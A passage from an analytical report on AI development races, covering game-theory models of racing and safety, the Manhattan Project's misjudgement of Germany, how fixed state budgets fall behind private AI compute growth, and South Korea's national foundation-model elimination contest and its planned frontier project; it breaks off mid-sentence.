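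In Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing companies, only racing is stable when the danger is low, only holding back is stable when it is high, and either can be stable when it is moderate. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

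Much of the disagreement over openness comes from different assumptions about what competitors learn and whether they can respond. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong their rival is and then choose their level of safety once, so neither can reward the other for holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms see what their rival is doing and can respond. A government that lets inspectors check whether it has paused is therefore more likely to calm a race than one that publishes its AI model's test scores, which only show rivals how strong it is.

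Whether a state should race is a separate question. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) treats the choice as depending on the capability gap, the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, stress that racing can cause a rival to race too.

### How people behave in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on 338 people recruited online. Each played a company competing against one rival. In every round, players chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more immediately. The player further ahead at the end won a prize, but winners who had made unsafe choices risked losing everything they had earned.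 The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Both hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance failed. People in the 90 percent group did not choose safety more often than those in the 60 percent group, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was imitation. If the players were level and a participant had just chosen safety, their odds of making an unsafe choice were about 80 percent higher when the rival had just made one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices if both players had just chosen safety, but the difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimate was that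 being ahead went with slightly more unsafe choices.

If followers do take more risks, that can be consistent with the finding that they spend less. A firm pays for its spending whether or not it wins. In this experiment, only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, so players who expected to lose could take risks without expecting to suffer it. A lagging programme could likewise cut both its budget and its safety testing.

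However, the players were individuals who risked only their own small earnings. A government whose mistake could kill its own citizens may behave differently.

### The German atomic bomb

A rival's effect on a programme's speed and caution depends on what the state believes about that rival, and the belief can be badly wrong. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a new kind of bomb. The scientists who began the American work, several of them refugees from Europe, thought they were in a close race and might be losing.

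At first nobody knew whether a bomb was practical. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was much narrower. That year the US Army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project, while the German authorities decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb and left their physicists with a small programme of reactor research. The Americans sped up because they did not know that their rival had effectively left the race. By 1944 the project was costing 0.4 percent of American GDP.

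Armstrong's formula gives an idea of how such a mistake can affect safety. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.8 ahead but thinks it is only 0.3 ahead. It chooses a safety level of 0.3 when its actual lead allowed 0.8, which raises the chance of disaster from 0.2 to 0.7. If the leader makes the opposite mistake and thinks it is 0.8 ahead when it is only 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a follower that notices can win with a level just under 0.5. The leader then loses the race, but the chance of disaster is lower than if it had judged its lead correctly.

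A state at war will prefer to overestimate its rival. Given what the Americans knew in 1942, it was reasonable for them to assume the worst about Germany. The physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but Emery-Xu et al. report that some worry remained until the first test. They attribute the decision to continue partly to uncertainty about Germany.

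The Manhattan Project continued after the Allies learned that they had overestimated Germany's progress. In November 1944 the Allied intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because its original purpose had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

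By then the war with Japan had given the project another purpose, and most of its money was already spent. Fear of a rival had started the project, but a sponsor close to a result has its own reasons to finish. In the race models, by contrast, a leader slows down as soon as it learns that its rival has quit.

### What the models leave out

Each competitor in these models has one estimate of the gap and one aim. A state programme involves a legislature that approves the money, an agency that spends it, managers who run the programme, and companies that do much of the work. These groups can disagree about the rival and want different things from the race.

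When a state falls behind, its legislature can increase spending even though the models predict a cut. A firm that loses ground usually spends less because it is less likely to win the prize. But politicians may find it easier to vote for a programme when they think their country is losing, as Congress's alarm about Japan showed in the 1980s. An agency that gains from such alarm has little reason to calm it. A programme with fixed stages would tend to get its largest budget increases after a rival's announcement, whether or not the announcement described real progress. It could also lose support once the alarm faded, even if its own results were good.

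Annual budgets slow a programme's response to a rival. Firms in Grossman and Shapiro's model change their spending as soon as a rival draws level, but an American agency starts preparing its budget request more than a year before the money arrives. In Fudenberg's 1983 model, a similar delay lets a follower catch up before the leader can respond. A programme partway through a stage can move money between projects, but it cannot quickly get more.

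A programme facing a rival can quickly become less careful. If the budget and the deadline are both fixed, a manager who wants to go faster may only be able to promise less or spend less time on testing. A fixed budget limits how much a race can cost, but pressure that would otherwise have raised spending could lead the programme to take risks instead. The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu show this pressure to take risks, because each competitor's capability is fixed and it can go faster only by giving up safety. But neither model lets a competitor spend more instead, so they cannot show whether a race is more dangerous with a fixed budget than with a flexible one.

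A safety check at the end of each stage could help keep a programme from rushing to beat a rival. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes checkpoints at which the staff of a hypothetical American government project would have to show that the next stage was safe before starting it. It also proposes a team to track rivals' progress. If the people running the safety checks also saw that team's estimates, a report that a rival was close could lead them to relax the checks just when they were most needed.

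Programme managers may want to continue at a point where a follower in the patent models would quit, so a soft budget constraint can keep a programme going for years after it has clearly fallen behind. One advantage of continuing is that a lagging programme with several research teams still at work could overtake the leader through a lucky breakthrough.

Private firms make it harder to say who is racing. Each team in Armstrong's model controls its own capability and safety, but a ministry controls only the work it pays for, and companies in the same country may be ahead of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 models, the danger depends on the most advanced competitor, so a pause by a state programme would not reduce the danger if a private laboratory was further ahead and carried on.

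A domestic company's product can also make a state programme's milestones out of date, even if the foreign rival the programme was created to beat has done nothing. The sponsor could then bring forward the next review gate and change the goal, or keep to the plan and deliver something that is no longer needed. The race models offer no guidance on this choice because they assume a fixed goal.

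## Can a fixed budget keep up with the growth of AI compute?

The companies most likely to overtake a state programme have been multiplying their spending on compute every year. A fixed budget buys more compute each year because chips improve, but the companies buy the same chips with growing budgets.

### Three growth rates

According to *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Since 2023, the computing power per dollar spent on AI chips has risen 49 percent a year.

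All three are estimates, since developers publish few of the figures. Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. If they know how many chips a developer used and for how long, they can multiply the number of chips by the time, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed reached in practice, often about 40 percent. For example, 100,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed, would carry out about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Epoch AI is 90 percent confident that growth has been between fourfold and sixfold a year. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that data on closed models have been scarce since early 2025.

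Cost is harder to define, because a developer goes on using its chips after the training run ends. In an earlier study, Epoch AI counted only the energy and the part of the hardware's value that the final run used up, and found that this cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, well below the current figure. By this measure, if a $4 billion cluster lasts four years, a 100-day run uses up about $270 million of its value. But a state that has no cluster and cannot rent one would have to pay the whole $4 billion before it could start training.

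For the third rate, Epoch AI adds up the top speeds of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides the total by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. The 49 percent is the trend over twelve quarters ending in 2025, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. Value for money rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

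The three rates are consistent. Spending grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the same money buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, so the compute purchased grows by a factor of about 5.2 a year. Most of that growth comes from spending.

### The shrinking share

Suppose a government spends the same sum every year on one large training run, and in the first year this equals what the leading developer spends. If chips become *p* times better value each year, the government's compute grows by a factor of *p*. The leader's spending also grows by a factor of *g*, so its compute grows by *g* × *p*. After *t* years, the government can therefore afford this fraction of the leader's compute:

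share = 1 / *g*ᵗ

The chip term *p* has cancelled out, because better chips help every buyer. Only the growth in the leader's spending matters.

If that spending grows 2.5-fold a year, the fixed budget buys about one sixteenth of the leader's compute after three years and one hundredth after five. At the current rate of 3.5-fold a year, it buys one forty-third after three years and about one five-hundredth after five.

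Whether a fixed budget can keep up depends on whose spending it is compared with. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies, which build most of the data centres, has grown more slowly, at about 70 percent a year.

| Measure of spending | Growth per year | Share after 3 years | Share after 5 years |
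|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies' capital spending | 1.7× | 1/5 | 1/14 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 1/27 | 1/243 |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5× | 1/43 | 1/525 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 1/64 | 1/1,024 |

At the current growth rate, a programme that started with $100 million a year would need $350 million in its second year and about $4.3 billion in its fourth to hold its position. No legislature discussed so far in this report has raised a research budget nearly that fast.

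It may be more useful to measure the gap in time, because a model trained with one forty-third of the compute is not forty-three times worse. After four years, the fixed budget buys about five times as much compute as it did at the start (1.49⁴ is 4.9). The leader had that much after one year, so the programme is three years behind. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and the best model's score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. A three-year lag would therefore mean a gap of about 42 points if the programme used no newer methods than the leader had three years earlier.

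Growth in the leading developers' training compute may slow. Some of it has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown 1.4-fold a year. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and on the current trend runs would reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and developers did not add chips to compensate, training costs would grow 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold.

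AI companies could also run short of money. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that four of the five technology companies that invest most in AI spent more than they earned from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's AI chips, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

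The growth of AI compute showed little sign of stopping by late 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, cites a Bloomberg count of what Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to spend on data centres, leases and energy. A programme that began just before a slowdown would fall behind more slowly, but its planners would have to guess when the slowdown would start.

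### From public to private computers

Governments and universities owned about 60 percent of the total performance of the largest AI computers in 2019 and 15 percent in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Companies' share rose from under 40 percent to about 80 percent, and jointly owned systems made up the rest. The paper covers about 500 systems, each of which had at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance when it opened.

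Over this period, the performance of the leading public computers grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold. The performance of public machines relative to company systems therefore fell by about 30 percent a year. By March 2025, El Capitan, a US government machine and the largest known public system, had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI.

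The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Pilz and colleagues still think the shift in ownership is reliable and may be larger than they measured, because governments disclose more about their computers than companies do. Governments can also use computers they don't own by renting them from companies through the cloud, but a fixed budget then buys less when rental prices rise. According to Epoch AI, the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, which would have cut what a fixed rental budget could buy by almost a quarter.

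Five companies expect to spend as much as $828 billion on capital in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's total of their own forecasts. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, up to $88 billion. Amazon's forecast works out to about $300 million every twelve hours, which is roughly what the British government spent on Isambard-AI, the country's fastest computer, according to Olson (2026) in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*.

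Researchers compare computers of different designs by how many H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, it would take to match them. The European Union plans five large sites, each equal to at least 100,000 H100s. It plans to support them with a €20 billion fund, which the think tank interface says will cover about a third of the capital cost. At that minimum size, the five sites together would have a third of the computing power of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100s.

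A programme that only trains models does not need to match all this investment, since companies also use their data centres to serve customers and run ordinary cloud services. A fairer comparison is with one developer's spending. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A state budget equal to Anthropic's 2023 spending would cover about four days at the company's third-quarter 2026 rate.

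### The reply from efficiency and open models

The calculation so far covers only compute, which is a means to building capable models. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, and a programme can use many of these methods without paying for their discovery. It can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which costs less than learning to produce such answers from raw data. Or it can download and improve an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that training produced.

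Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI puts the yearly fall in the cost of running models at between 9-fold and 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. Both figures measure the price of using a finished model, which also falls as chips improve, so the cost of training one may fall at a different rate. The gain from training on another model's answers is harder to isolate, since developers rarely reveal how much of their data came from other models.

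Open-weight models keep followers fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched frontier performance within about a year. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier.

Falling costs make an absolute target much easier to reach. Suppose a ministry wants a model that drafts contracts as well as today's best, and reaching that level would now cost 25 times its annual budget. If that cost falls fivefold a year, the ministry can afford the model in two years without a budget increase.

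More efficient methods help less when the target is set relative to the leader, because the leader can usually adopt the same methods and apply them to a bigger budget. If both sides need only a fifth of the compute for a given result, neither gains on the other, just as when chips get cheaper for both.

Open models and other models' answers are an exception. They help only developers that are behind, since the leader has no stronger model to copy, so they limit how far behind a programme can fall. A team that could always start from an open-weight model about seven months old would be in a far better position than one that had fallen three years behind. But it could not overtake the leader this way, and it would depend on other developers continuing to publish their models. A government that requires its own teams to train a model from scratch gives up much of this help.

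Olson describes a British aim to have AI good enough for a bank or an oil company to use if it loses access to an American model. Olson says this threat became real in June 2026, when the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The aim fits the efficiency argument well because a replacement has to do the company's work, which is closer to an absolute target than to matching the frontier.

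### What could an Apollo-sized budget buy?

A government could spend far more if it treated AI as a national emergency. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated that an American national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They assumed ample political support and were not predicting that such a project would happen.

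Berg and Ho based their budgets on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of US GDP, equal to about $122 billion a year in 2025, and funding for NASA, which ran Apollo, peaked at 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. They assumed that the government would spend at the Apollo rate for three years, with 80 percent going on hardware whose performance per dollar improved 1.3 times each year. All the chips would then work on one model for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, which was doubled to allow for less precise arithmetic. This gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or half as much at the Manhattan rate.

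In their second method, they assumed that the government would take control of most of the country's AI chips. Extrapolating from Nvidia's sales, they expected these chips to equal about 27 million H100s, enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Both methods need updating. If the Apollo-sized spending began in 2027, two years of progress at 1.49-fold a year would make the first chips 2.2 times as cost-effective as those in 2025. If that rate continued for the rest of the project, the original formula would give about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029.

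Despite having more compute, an Apollo-sized project would be behind the largest private training run by the end of 2029 if private runs kept growing fivefold a year. Grok 4, an xAI model from 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and growth at that rate would take the largest private run to about 7 × 10²⁹. The trend may well break before then, but the comparison shows how much the companies' budgets have grown. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to 3 percent of US GDP, or almost four times the Apollo share.

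The second method still gives the government an advantage. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. If the total tripled in 2026, as Epoch AI thought likely, and the United States had three quarters of it, the country would have the equivalent of 45 million H100s by the end of the year. Working together for 100 days, these chips could also perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, three years sooner than chips bought with an Apollo-sized budget. The government would have to interrupt every service that runs on them, and linking scattered data centres might prove impractical. But a government could gain more computing power by using its legal authority to combine rival companies' computers than by buying its own chips.

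Time would be a limit as well as compute. Berg and Ho point out that developers usually work up to a very large training run through smaller experiments, which take time however many chips are available.

### Chips, power and export controls

A budget provides no computing power until the hardware works. According to Epoch AI, developers need about two years to build a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost at $38 billion. If the leading company systems keep growing 2.7-fold a year, a public data centre designed to match the largest of them when ministers approve it will have about one eighth of the largest system's performance when it opens. Specifying the chip model in the initial contract makes this worse, because by the time the centre opens, the same money would buy chips more than twice as good.

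xAI built the first part of Colossus in just over four months, while Berg and Ho say that 16 months would normally be impressive for a similar project. A ministry that has to hold a public tender and wait for next year's appropriation is unlikely to match either time.

Large companies also wait for deliveries. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that Microsoft lowered its forecast of annual capital spending by $5 billion in October 2026 because other firms were late in supplying data centre capacity. Another of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* traces the 2025 shortage of AI chips to two bottlenecks: fast memory and the specialised packaging that joins it to the processor. A government can subsidise new factories for these, but the factories would probably open too late for a three-year programme.

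Electricity may take even longer to secure. Berg and Ho estimated that their national project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and judging by past projects, a power station of over 3 gigawatts takes about five years to build. They thought the government could avoid the wait by claiming gas-fired plants already due to open in 2027. Private developers now want that power too. OpenAI alone expected its data centres to reach more than ten gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025.

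The assumption that every buyer benefits from better chips fails under export controls. Nvidia designed the H20 for China and made it slow enough to satisfy American export rules. On Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on H20s in the third quarter of 2025 bought about one seventh as much peak computing power as a dollar spent on GB300s, Nvidia's best-selling chip at the time. Peak speed understates the H20's value for some work, especially running finished models, where memory matters more. If controls prevented a country from buying better chips than it had at the start, its fixed budget would buy about 1/140 of the leader's compute after three years, instead of 1/43.

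Rivalry between states can disrupt the chip supply of even the state that imposes export controls, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Berg and Ho warn that a conflict over Taiwan might persuade the United States to launch a national project, but would also make Nvidia less likely to deliver the chips the project needed.

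## What happened to South Korea's elimination contest when the frontier moved?

South Korea's national AI programme has struggled to keep up with the frontier, and export controls do not explain why, since the country can buy Nvidia's best chips. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the programme in June 2025 to develop a Korean foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that companies can adapt for their own products. It set a relative target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, to be reached through an elimination contest. By October 2026, with three teams still competing, the ministry was planning a second and far more expensive project to reach the frontier.

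### Five teams, six months at a time

Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage each led one of the five original teams. According to Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive*, the ministry planned to evaluate the teams every six months and keep four in the first half of 2026, three in the second half and two in 2027. LG's team promised to exceed the target and outperform the world's best models.

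The government offered chips, data and help with staff costs. For the second half of 2025, it budgeted 31 billion won (about $23 million) to rent 1,000 chips for one team. It also supplied data worth 10 billion won in total and gave each team 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud leased chips to the programme while competing in it, so they did not qualify for free ones until the second half of 2026.

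| Stage | Teams | Chips per supported team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 5 | 1,000 (budgeted) | Naver Cloud and NC AI out, January 2026 |
| First half of 2026 | 4, including Motif | about 768 | Motif out, August 2026 |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 | about 1,000 | Decision due February 2027 |
| 2027 | 2 | 1,000 (planned) | Not yet begun |

The ministry raised each team's chip allowance by only about 30 percent between the second and third stages, while frontier training compute, at its recent rate of growth, more than doubles every six months. Officials put the cost of the third stage's chips at about 40 billion won per team for six months, or 120 billion won for all three teams, according to 안's (2026) account of the ministry's August briefing, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*.

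The contest has also fallen slightly behind schedule. The ministry planned the first evaluation for December 2025 but announced the results in mid-January. It expected to finish the second in June or July 2026 but finished in August. It has moved the choice of the final two from the end of 2026 to February 2027.

### What counts as a model built from scratch?

In each round, the ministry gave up to 40 points for benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities), 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user evaluations. In the first round, ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 users with experience of AI tried services built on the models. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that LG's team came first with 90.2 points and that the average was 79.7.

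Some of the benchmark points were easy to get. Ten of the 40 came from tests that the ministry had agreed with individual teams to suit their goals, and LG and Upstage both scored full marks on these. LG had the highest score on 13 well-known international tests used to compare the models with the world's best, but it was only 14.4 out of 20.

Naver Cloud was eliminated because its model used open-source encoders with weights that someone else had trained. Encoders turn images or sound into numbers that the rest of the model can process, and Naver used them so that its model could handle video and sound as well as text. The licences permitted Naver to reuse the weights, but the ministry's rules required any team that started from an open design to wipe the weights and train them again on data it had obtained itself.

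Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed ones were a minor part of its project. The ministry did not consider this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) also quotes the vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, as saying that the guidelines had included examples and that, as far as he knew, Naver had not asked about the encoders beforehand.

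The rule makes sense if the aim is to have Korean engineers who can train every part of a model, but less so as protection against a foreign supplier, since nobody could withdraw encoders that Naver had already downloaded under an open licence. The ministry seems to have recognised that the rule was too vague. After removing Naver, it promised more detailed guidelines on building "from scratch". Ryu suggested that these might score models by their degree of originality, in which case Naver might have lost points but stayed in the contest.

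Since NC AI went out in the same round, the ministry had three teams left instead of the four it had planned. It opened the empty place to applicants, including the two teams it had just removed. Naver declined. Motif Technologies, a start-up, won the place and joined in February, with the same amount of time and support as the others. The other three had already started, because the ministry was renting chips for them and did not want the chips to sit idle. Critics complained that the government had changed its rules mid-contest.

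### The highest benchmark score goes out

On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif, although it had done much better than the other teams on one of the second round's benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The index combines many tests into one score, and Motif's model, Motif 3, ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China.

*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the four index scores. The third column below assumes the ministry divided each score by four to fit the 25 points it set aside for the index.

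| Team | Index score | Points in the contest | Share of Motif's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | 11.75 | 100% | Out |
| Upstage | 37 | 9.25 | 79% | Through |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 8.75 | 74% | Through |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 7.75 | 66% | Through |

That assumption is consistent with Motif's complaint that its 16-point lead over LG shrank to about four points in the ministry's scoring. Oddly, it also implies that the four teams earned nearly 90 percent of the available points on domestic tests run by a government agency, but less than 40 percent on the international index. The teams averaged 22.5 out of 40 on benchmarks. If about 9.4 of those points came from the index, the other 13.1 came from the agency's tests, which were worth 15.

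The gap between the best and worst teams was 5 points in user evaluations and 2.4 in expert assessments. Motif's lead over Upstage on the index was worth only 2.5 points, so a poor result with users could easily cancel it. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, quotes Ryu as saying that Motif had outstanding technology but scored somewhat lower on usability. The ministry praised SK Telecom for large commercial deployments and Upstage for building its model into the internet portal Daum. A small research company would struggle to match either in six months.

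Motif filed an objection but said it was not trying to rejoin the contest. It asked for the detailed scores, the experts' reasons, and confirmation that users had not known which company's model they were testing. The last request matters because LG and SK Telecom are household names in Korea. The ministry answered that the teams had agreed to the criteria in advance and that practical use was one of the project's goals. It had withheld individual scores to avoid harming the companies. Ryu had already said that the 185 members of the public, whose votes were worth 10 points, had not changed who was eliminated.

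There was also a dispute about whether teams had tuned their models to do well on published tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, was told there was no evidence of systematic memorisation, and left the scores unchanged.

### How far were the teams from 95 percent?

Motif 3 scored 47 and ranked tenth, so the best model in the world must have scored at least 47. A team therefore needed at least 44.7 to reach 95 percent of the best score. Upstage scored highest of the three teams that went through, with 37, which was at most 79 percent of the best score. SK Telecom reached at most 74 percent and LG at most 66 percent.

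Motif would have met the target only if the best model had scored 49.5 or less. For that, the top ten models would have had to be within three points of each other, and in October Ryu was still saying that the gap with the frontier needed to be closed.

The index is only one measure of the target. A team could do better on tests in Korean, which matter to the public bodies expected to use these models. But Ryu himself used international comparisons when he said in August that the gap with the world's top models had narrowed since the first stage. That may well be true, but the best remaining team's gap was still more than four times as wide as the target allowed.

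### Why the ministry started a second project

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a preview of Claude Mythos, which it withheld from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Korean officials concluded that the competition had changed. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argued that South Korea needed a frontier model to deal with cybersecurity threats, and that dependence could leave it subordinate to other states as the United States and China compete.

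By the end of August, Bae was publicly questioning whether a contest designed in 2025 still suited a field that changes every three to six months. In late September, newspapers reported that the ministry was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation. Bae replied on Facebook that the contest would go on and that Korea should pursue frontier AI at the same time. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) also quotes the ministry as saying it had not decided whether to end the contest.

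The ministry had apparently begun to look beyond the contest well before this. At a parliamentary audit in October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha asked why the ministry would not publish a draft budget it had reportedly sent to the finance authorities on 29 May. Bae offered to let Park's office read the draft but said the finance authorities opposed releasing it. Park's question implied that the draft already included the frontier project. If it did, the ministry asked for the money less than two months after the Mythos preview and almost three months before it eliminated Motif, so the second-round scores cannot have been the reason for the change.

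The first idea was to give the new project to the contest's two winners. 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, reports Bae's explanation for dropping it. The contest gives each company about 1,000 chips, but the frontier project would provide more than 10,000, and the ministry feared being accused of favouring particular companies. It decided to hold an open call instead, and to buy a stake in the project rather than give a grant, so that the public could share in any profits.

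The ministry now describes the two programmes as separate tracks. The contest will produce models for particular industries and public services, while the new project will aim for the frontier. But the contest itself began as an attempt to build a frontier model, as Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out in Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). The new project has taken over that goal, leaving the contest with an easier one. Bae told lawmakers in October that he wanted the contest's models to get closer to the open-weight models used around the world.

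### What would 4.7 trillion won buy?

The frontier project is due to start in March 2027, a month after the ministry picks the contest's finalists. Its planned budget is 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion). The parts of that total come from the ministry's budget proposal, which 서 (2026) describes in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*.

| Item | Billion won |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chips of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation | 3,850 |
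| About a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality training data | 800 |
| Training specialists | 25 |
| Total | 4,675 |

The data budget is more than thirty times what the ministry set aside for all five teams' data in 2025. There are ten times as many chips as a finalist in the contest would get, and each should be faster. But the whole budget would cover only about a month of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

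Companies that join must also bring in private money. At the October audit, Park gave the total as 16 trillion won (about $12 billion), with 5 trillion from the government and 11 trillion from private investors, and asked whether the government would press companies to invest. The 11 trillion depends on investors who had not yet seen the final terms.

Officials have described the goal differently. Ryu spoke of competing with the leading Chinese open-source models. Government officials quoted in The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) wanted a model on par with the global frontier, and President Lee Jae Myung told the National Assembly in November that Korea's model should reach world-leading performance. These goals could be many months of progress apart. Choi urged the ministry to say what it wanted to achieve and how long it would take, because the frontier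 will have moved by next year.

The ministry asked for the money while its plans were still loose. Bae said on 6 October that he had proposed the project himself and that it was at the "ideation" stage, with some meeting minutes not yet written up. Later that month, the ministry still had not decided whether to set up a special company to run it. Park complained, in 송's *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문"* (2026), that a budget of 4 trillion won was based on a three-page document. Park opposes the government and has an interest in making the plan look careless, but Bae's own account was not much more reassuring.

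Little of the wider budget is for safety. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that the ministry planned to spend over 6 trillion won in 2027 on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won on making AI safe and trustworthy. Some of the ministry's other projects, such as tools to detect AI-assisted hacking, also protect the public, so the ratio of 224 to 1 exaggerates the imbalance.

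On 2 December the National Assembly passed a record 2027 budget of 825 trillion won by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. The Assembly added 10.3 trillion won to the government's proposal and cut 6.2 trillion. Neither *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026) nor *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정* (정, 2026), which breaks down the research spending, gives a final sum for the frontier project. The research budget contains 4 trillion won for AI, so if lawmakers approved the project's full planned cost of 4.7 trillion, at least some of it must be elsewhere in the budget.

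### Did the gates work?

The best argument for the contest is the quality of the models. All four second-round entries appeared on Epoch AI's list of notable AI models. An industry official who criticised the contest still thought it had enlarged the country's pool of skilled people. The ministry also removed Naver, one of Korea's largest technology companies, although theories of the soft budget constraint predict that it would look for reasons to keep the company. The contest was fairly cheap, since six months of chips for three teams cost about 2.5 percent of the frontier project's planned budget.

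It is harder to tell how much of this skill came from the contest. LG presented an earlier model, EXAONE 4.0, in July 2025, weeks after the programme launched. Motif joined about half a year after the other teams and still had the best index score, so much of its ability probably predated any state support. To measure the contest's effect, researchers would have to know what these companies would have built without it.

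The other reading is that the ministry spent a year choosing among teams while its goal moved out of their reach. I find no gate in the plan — 

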